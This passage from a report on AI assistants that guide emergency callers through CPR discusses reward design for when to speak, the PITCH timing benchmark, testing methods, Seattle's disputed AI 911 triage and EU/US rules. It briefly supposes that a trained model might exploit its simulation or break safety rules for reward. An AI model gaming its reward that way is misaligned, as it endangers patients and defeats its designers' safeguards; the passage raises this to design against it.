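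They traced this to the penalty for a needless reply, which the reward divided by the number of moments when silence was right. Suppose a call has one moment that needs a reply and 200 that don't. A perfect reply earns about 2.6 points (B), and a needless one loses 0.5/200, or 0.0025 (C). The model should then speak whenever its chance of being right, p, exceeds C / (B + C), or about 0.1%. The reward therefore encourages more needless replies when emergencies are rarer, which is the opposite of what a dispatch service needs.

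Liang and colleagues' reward counts every reply. In its simplest form it is

2 × credit for good replies / (number of replies + number of moments that needed one)

The reward is twice the number of good replies, divided by the total number of replies plus the number of moments that needed one. If one moment needs a reply and the assistant gives one good reply, it scores 2/(1 + 1), or 1. If it adds three needless replies, the score falls to 2/(4 + 1), or 0.4. Training with one version of this reward cut replies from 4.0 per needed moment to 1.6 and raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.40. A stricter version raised the share of replies that were well timed from 16% to 42%, but lowered the share of needed moments that the assistant caught from 65% to 30%.

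That would be a bad tradeoff for cardiac arrest, where a miss does far more harm than a needless question. Liang and colleagues chose the weights by hand and suggest deriving them from the harms involved in each use. The formula would also need a rule for calls in which the assistant doesn't need to say anything, as is the case in most emergency calls.

### A recipe for CPR guidance

The recipe below combines these methods for one case, an assistant that guides an untrained caller through chest compressions. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

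The dispatch service first fixes the wording of each instruction, as in the earlier script. The timing model then only has to choose whether to stay silent or send one of about a dozen messages, which is much easier to learn than free conversation.

Next, reviewers go through recorded calls, including many that weren't cardiac arrests. For each instruction, they mark the first sign that the caller needed it, when there was enough evidence to give it, and when it stopped being useful. They judge this from what could be heard by then, regardless of what the dispatcher did, so that the model doesn't learn to copy the dispatcher's delays. They leave out stretches they can't agree on. The model first learns from these labels, with extra weight on the moments when it should speak so that it doesn't just learn to stay quiet.

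Untrained volunteers then follow the assistant's instructions on manikins with sensors, in rooms with a television on and other people talking. The timing model receives only the phone's audio, while the reward is calculated from the sensor data. The engineers record how long each volunteer takes to react, how often they stop to listen and which instructions they misunderstand. They use these measurements to build simulated callers, and add others who freeze, ignore questions or leave the phone behind, because no volunteer is as frightened as the daughter. They train the model on the simulated callers and regularly return it to the manikins, in case it has learned to exploit the simulation.

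The reward could look like this, with invented values:

| What happens | Points |
| --- | --- |
| A second of good compressions on someone who needs them | +1 |
| A second of compressions that are too shallow or too slow | +0.5 |
| A second without compressions | 0 |
| Any message from the assistant | −2 |
| An instruction to start compressions on someone who doesn't need them | −5 |
| Talking over the dispatcher without an immediate danger | −10 |

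Suppose the daughter is pressing too gently. Saying "Push harder" has a 60% chance of getting 20 seconds of good compressions, which adds 6 points on average. It also has a 20% chance of making her stop for three seconds, which subtracts 0.3 points on average. After the 2-point penalty for speaking, the message scores 3.7, so the assistant should say it. Now suppose she is already pushing as hard as she can, and repeating the message has only a 5% chance of helping. The score is now 0.5 − 0.3 − 2 = −1.8, so the assistant should stay silent. Without the penalty for speaking, the score would be 0.2 and the assistant would repeat the message.

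After training, engineers still have to set the threshold at which the assistant speaks, and reset it whenever they replace the model. Across the six timing models Talukder and Haque compared, the threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied by a factor of more than three.

Some rules should be built into the software rather than learned in training, because a model could learn to break them if doing so earned enough reward. The software should recheck each message just before speaking, and cancel it if the patient has woken or the dispatcher has already given the instruction. It should also tell a caller to leave a smoke-filled room, whatever the expected reward for another minute of chest compressions.

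## How can an assistant's timing and wording be tested?

Developers can test an assistant with the same manikins and simulated callers they use to train it, as long as they keep some scenarios out of the training. Neither is much like a real call, so developers need a series of tests that are increasingly close to a real emergency.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
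| Recorded conversations | Whether people approve of the assistant's moments and words | How anyone would have responded |
| Simulated people | Whether it copes with a conversation that changes, including rare dangers | Whether real people behave that way |
| Staged emergencies | What people do with their hands | What they do when a life is at stake |
| Shadow mode | How often it is right on real calls, and how early | Whether its messages help |
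| Randomized or stepped introduction | Whether callers and patients do better | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

In the early tests, a failure is more informative than a success. An assistant that talks over the dispatcher in a recording will probably do so on a live call, but one that waits for the dispatcher to finish may still confuse the caller.

### Recorded conversations

*When Should AI Chime In?* introduced PITCH, a benchmark that tests timing separately from wording. The researchers had 89 people chat by text in groups of two to four, either about research or about plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped them, such as the price of a bus fare. Group members then marked the best time for each message to appear and the earliest and latest acceptable times, or said it shouldn't appear at all. They made 1,091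 judgements on 35 conversations.

Group members all chose the same best moment for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one moment that everyone accepted. When they reconsidered after seeing each other's choices, they kept their original best moment 85% of the time. The researchers took this as real disagreement, so they counted a model as right if it matched anyone's choice, rather than averaging the choices, which might have produced a moment that nobody wanted.

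They tested 15 models in 28 configurations. The models didn't have to write anything, only decide when to send each message.

| Who decided, and what they could see | Matched someone's best moment | Within someone's acceptable period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models, whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, nothing ahead | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| People from outside the group, nothing ahead | 23.7% | 53.7% |
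| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Models that had to decide live spoke too early for everyone 46% of the time and too late for everyone 1% of the time. This may be because they rarely considered timing. Their written reasoning gave the message's relevance as the only reason to speak in 93% of cases and included the option of waiting for a better moment in 0.14%. A developer who tests an assistant on complete transcripts could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will time its messages on a live call.

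The comparison with people is less clear. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's best moment 32.8% of the time. The outsiders' five-point lead could easily be chance, because they made only 192 choices.

PITCH also can't test very well whether an assistant stays silent when it should. Only 4% of the judgements were that a message shouldn't appear, because participants had written the messages to be useful. Speaking early is a less serious mistake in an emergency than in a chat about hotels. A dispatch service could still use the method by asking dispatchers to mark the acceptable moments for a message in calls they took themselves.

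Researchers have also used recordings to test what an assistant says, and early results were poor. TechTarget's *AI Voice Assistants Insufficient for Layperson CPR Instructions* describes a test in which only 12% of 32 replies from voice assistants gave spoken CPR instructions. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes another early test, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot failed to ask for the address in five of ten scripted emergencies where the caller was unsure whether the patient was breathing.

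Newer models do much better. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, popular models covered an average of 90% of the essential steps in simulated emergencies, such as where to press. They covered 70% of the finer points, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The researchers then built ChatCPR, an open-source assistant based on dispatchers' training materials, and compared its instructions with those dispatchers gave on 12 real 911 calls.

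| | Dispatchers | ChatCPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic steps covered | 85% | 100% |
| Finer points covered | 63% | 99% |

The headline overstates the result, because no bystander followed ChatCPR's instructions on those calls. The dispatchers also had frightened callers to deal with. A checklist that gives credit for every step mentioned can favour a long answer over a usable one. The half-minute answer in the section on wording would score well on such a checklist, though the daughter would struggle to follow it. The researchers want to test whether ChatCPR is easy to follow and works in chaotic settings.

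### Simulated people who do as they're told

Unlike a recording, a simulated caller can respond to the assistant. Hsu and colleagues showed with simulated pilots that this is useful for finding out when an assistant runs out of time. But the simulated pilots complied so readily that they can make the worse of two assistants look better.

Testing with simulated callers who always obey can hide the benefit of checking that callers have followed each instruction. Suppose one assistant gives each instruction once, and another also checks that the caller has followed it. With the simulated callers, the first gets compressions started after 60 seconds and the second after 75, so the first looks better. But if three in ten real callers miss an instruction, the first assistant leaves them waiting, while the second notices and repeats it.

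Designers can check whether simulated callers respond as real callers have. In the Australian calls, people agreed to CPR far more often when dispatchers announced it than when dispatchers asked about it. If simulated callers agree 95% of the time with either wording, they can't help a designer choose between the two. Simulated callers that pass this check may still be unrealistic, because the language model playing them may have been trained on the study.

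Engineers should also report results separately for cooperative and uncooperative callers, because an average over mostly cooperative callers could hide failures with uncooperative ones.

### Staged emergencies

Staged emergencies let researchers measure what people do under repeatable conditions. *Effect of a smartphone application on dispatcher-assisted CPR and AED response*, a randomized simulation study of a phone app in Bangkok, points out that researchers could not ethically or practically standardize real cardiac arrests.

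Evidence on AI voices that guide untrained people is still limited. *Digital therapeutics into geriatric cardiovascular emergency care* calls AI voice guidance for CPR effective in simulations but says its value in real emergencies is unclear. *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* reviewed 15 publications, all but one of which were proofs of concept that didn't use AI to train anyone. Silva and colleagues found six studies of support during resuscitation, but these were about heart rhythms, defibrillation and similar signals, not about coaching a bystander. *Establishing AI-driven evaluation standards and human-in-the-loop guidance for digital first aid education* says nobody has adequately checked how often AI first-aid advice would directly harm a patient.

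Studies of related systems have useful test designs, even where their results don't carry over. In *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), people gave CPR to a manikin while augmented-reality glasses guided them. A hidden tube could make the manikin "bleed", to test how well people noticed what else was happening while they followed the guidance. A test of a voice assistant could include a similar surprise, because someone might give good compressions but listen so closely to the assistant that they miss smoke coming from the stove.

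The same study was also easier than a real emergency because the room was quiet, tape marked where to press, and only 9 of the 30 people whose results counted had no hands-on CPR experience. In the Bangkok simulation, the volunteers who played bystanders for the dispatchers had practised the procedure first. A test of wording needs to check, among other things, whether people misunderstand an instruction, and volunteers who have practised are less likely to do so.

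*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) had 12 people carry out the same task three times: without help, with paper instructions and with an AI agent. The order varied between people, which helps separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of practice. This design is efficient for recipes but suits emergencies badly, because a repeated cardiac arrest scenario no longer surprises volunteers, and after one round of CPR they are no longer untrained. A trial of emergency guidance should give each volunteer only one assistant, even though this requires more volunteers.

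In the Spanish pilot study, Caplliure-Llopis and colleagues had an ambulance team attend the home so that the dispatchers would not learn that the calls were simulated. This made the test more realistic for the dispatchers, but not for the callers, who knew that the patient was a manikin. It also occupied an ambulance team that someone else might have needed.

Putting volunteers under stress is harder. Laboratories use mock interviews and ice-cold water, which are unpleasant but safe. However, this stress has nothing to do with the patient, so a volunteer who has just had a mock interview might do worse than a caller who is just as anxious about the patient. Researchers could instead make the simulated emergency itself stressful, with an actor shouting, a smoke alarm going off and a late ambulance.

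Testers should warn volunteers beforehand that the scene may upset them, let them stop at any time and talk to them afterwards. They shouldn't make anyone believe that a relative is dying. A staged test will therefore leave out the worst of the fear, and a developer should treat its results as optimistic.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the assistant runs on live calls and records its alerts without showing them to anyone. These calls include real accents, bad lines and barking dogs, and cardiac arrests are as rare as they usually are. Researchers later compare the alerts with hospital records or a registry of cardiac arrests to calculate how many arrests the assistant caught, how many needless alerts it raised and how much sooner than the dispatcher it recognised an arrest.

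A short test can mislead because it includes too few cases. If an assistant catches 45 of the 50 cardiac arrests in a month, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If five of the 50 callers spoke little English, the service would learn almost nothing about how well the assistant works for people like them. A service should therefore decide in advance how many cases it needs, including for groups of callers the assistant may understand less well.

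Shadow mode works well for testing an alert on a dispatcher's screen but less well for testing a voice that guides a caller. The caller never hears the assistant's first instruction, so the rest of the call follows the dispatcher's instructions. Researchers can judge whether the assistant would have started at the right moment, but not whether its fifth instruction would have made sense to a caller who had heard the first four.

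### Live trials

Only a live trial can show whether the assistant helps. The Copenhagen trial randomized alerts, so the same dispatchers worked both with and without them. A service could instead randomly assign each dispatcher to work always with the assistant or always without it, but it would need more dispatchers because some are much better than others. A region with many call centres could introduce the assistant at one centre after another in random order, as the sepsis trial did with hospital wards. This gives staff time to get used to the system, but other changes over the same period can distort the result.

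To detect a slow rise in overrides like the one in Seoul, a trial should probably run for more than a year.

Such trials are rare, and published research on AI in dispatch seems to have slowed. Of the 18 studies Lee and colleagues found, 12 came out between 2021 and 2023, and only six between 2024 and August 2026. Lee and colleagues left out preprints and conference papers, where much AI research appears, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. The survey Carey reported suggests call centres are adopting AI anyway.

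### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what can go wrong.

| Measure | How to count it | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed needs | Share of moments when somebody needed a message and got none in time | Reviewers should mark the needs before they see what the assistant did |
| Needless messages per hour | Messages nobody needed, divided by hours of listening | A low average can hide a burst during one bad call |
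| Delay to correct action | Time from the first sign of need until the person does the right thing | Some people never do it |
| Errors after an interruption | Mistakes on the next step, compared with the same step without an interruption | People may not slow down or notice |
| Recovery from wrong advice | Share of people who spot a planted mistake, and how long they take | Researchers can plant mistakes only in staged tests |
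| Later willingness to heed | Response to a correct message after several needless ones | It may take months to change |

Delay is the easiest measure to get wrong, because the average leaves out callers who never start compressions. Suppose that with one assistant, 50 of 100 callers start after a minute and the rest never start. With another, the same 50 start after a minute and 30 more start after two and a half minutes. The second assistant is better, but its average delay is 94 seconds, against 60 for the first. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how many callers started within one, two and three minutes.

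Planted mistakes matter because people may follow a usually correct voice without checking what it says. Testing only correct advice would not have revealed the danger in the icing experiment. In a CPR test, the assistant could wrongly tell the volunteer to press on the manikin's stomach, or to keep going after the manikin "wakes up".

A service should choose its main measure and decide what result would count as a failure before the test begins. Otherwise, a service with six measures can usually find one that improved.

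### Popular and worse

The table omits user ratings because they can favour the worse assistant. Suppose 100 callers use a gentle assistant that explains and reassures before each step, and 100 similar callers use a brisk one. Afterwards, each caller rates the assistant they used out of seven.

| | Gentle | Brisk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Callers who start compressions | 60 | 80 |
| Their average rating (all reply) | 6.5 | 5.5 |
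| Callers who never start | 40 | 20 |
| How many of those reply | 10 | 5 |
| Their average rating | 3 | 3 |
| **Average of all ratings received** | **6.0** | **5.4** |

The gentle assistant gets higher ratings, although 20 fewer patients receive compressions with it. Part of its lead in ratings arises because some people didn't reply. If everyone had replied, the average ratings would have been 5.1 and 5.0, which still wouldn't reflect the difference in how many patients received compressions.

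These numbers are invented, but lay people do seem to judge medical advice generously. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a study in which lay people rated ChatGPT-3.5's answers about cardiac arrest 4.6 out of 5 on average for overall value, while professionals rated them 4.0. One likely reason is that lay people can't see what an answer leaves out.

Ratings are still useful for finding out why people stopped listening. A caller might say that the voice made her feel stupid, which timing measurements would not reveal.

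### The Seattle dispute

Seattle's fire department has used AI prompts on live 911 calls since December 2023 and has no figures to share with the public on whether callers are better off. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, the original Seattle Times investigation, that the department signed an agreement with the Danish company Corti in 2019 and at first used its AI only on completed calls, to check that dispatchers had asked the right questions. This was a cautious start, but it tested the dispatchers rather than the alerts, so it wasn't shadow mode.

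The AI now monitors every medical call. When it classifies a case as minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. A wrong alert about cardiac arrest mostly ties up an ambulance unnecessarily, but a wrong transfer prompt could delay help. Callers on the nurse line who do need an ambulance may wait hours for it, and the city wasn't tracking those waits.

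The department replied that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" and that it doesn't penalize dispatchers who ignore a prompt. Corti said its role is to support clinical judgement, not override it. Rob Saka, a city councilmember, insisted that "humans must be in the loop", according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that by September, officials were considering whether to track ambulance waits.

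Human authority is a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the prompts work. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% (Corti had announced 50%), so the prompts probably changed what dispatchers did. The department's medical director had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but said in 2025 that this hadn't happened. He also said the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and should turn it on for more serious calls next. But the rise in transfers is a success only if the additional callers transferred didn't need an ambulance.

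The dispute grew in November 2026. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a later Seattle Times story, reports that a city technology officer recommended safeguards in 2019, including a plan to share details with the public. Experts called for a suspension because the department failed to act on that advice, according to EMS1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026).

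The department has been more open about a separate Corti product that takes notes for ambulance crews. It promises in its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) that crews will tell patients about the software and won't use it if a patient objects. The 911 callers in Beekman's investigation were given no such notice and no chance to object.

Defenders of the prompts could argue that suspending them might also do harm, if the prompts free ambulances for people who need them more. As a compromise, the city could run the prompts in shadow mode, recording them without showing them. It could then check how many of the callers the AI would have transferred needed an ambulance after all, how long they waited, and whether errors were more common for people with accents or disabilities. If the results were good, the city could show the prompts on a random half of calls. Some people would object to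 the AI listening at all, so the city would still have to tell callers that it is listening.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it evaluates and classifies emergency calls or helps decide whom to send and in what order. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds set beforehand, keep logs, and design the systems for human oversight. The Act also warns that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. It doesn't require a randomized trial, so a system could meet these requirements without anyone knowing whether it helps patients. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

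In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. In guidance from 2022, the Food and Drug Administration reasoned that people don't have time for such a review when a decision is time-critical, so an alert about a possible cardiac arrest would probably count as a device. The exemption also wouldn't apply to a voice that guides the daughter, because it covers only advice to professionals. The agency can revise its guidance, but both conditions are in the statute.

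Both sets of rules depend largely on what the maker intends the software to do. A general-purpose assistant not marketed for emergencies may fall outside them, although frightened people will ask it for help. In the United States, bystanders who give CPR have strong legal protection, but the ChatCPR researchers say it isn't yet clear how far this extends to someone following an AI's instructions.
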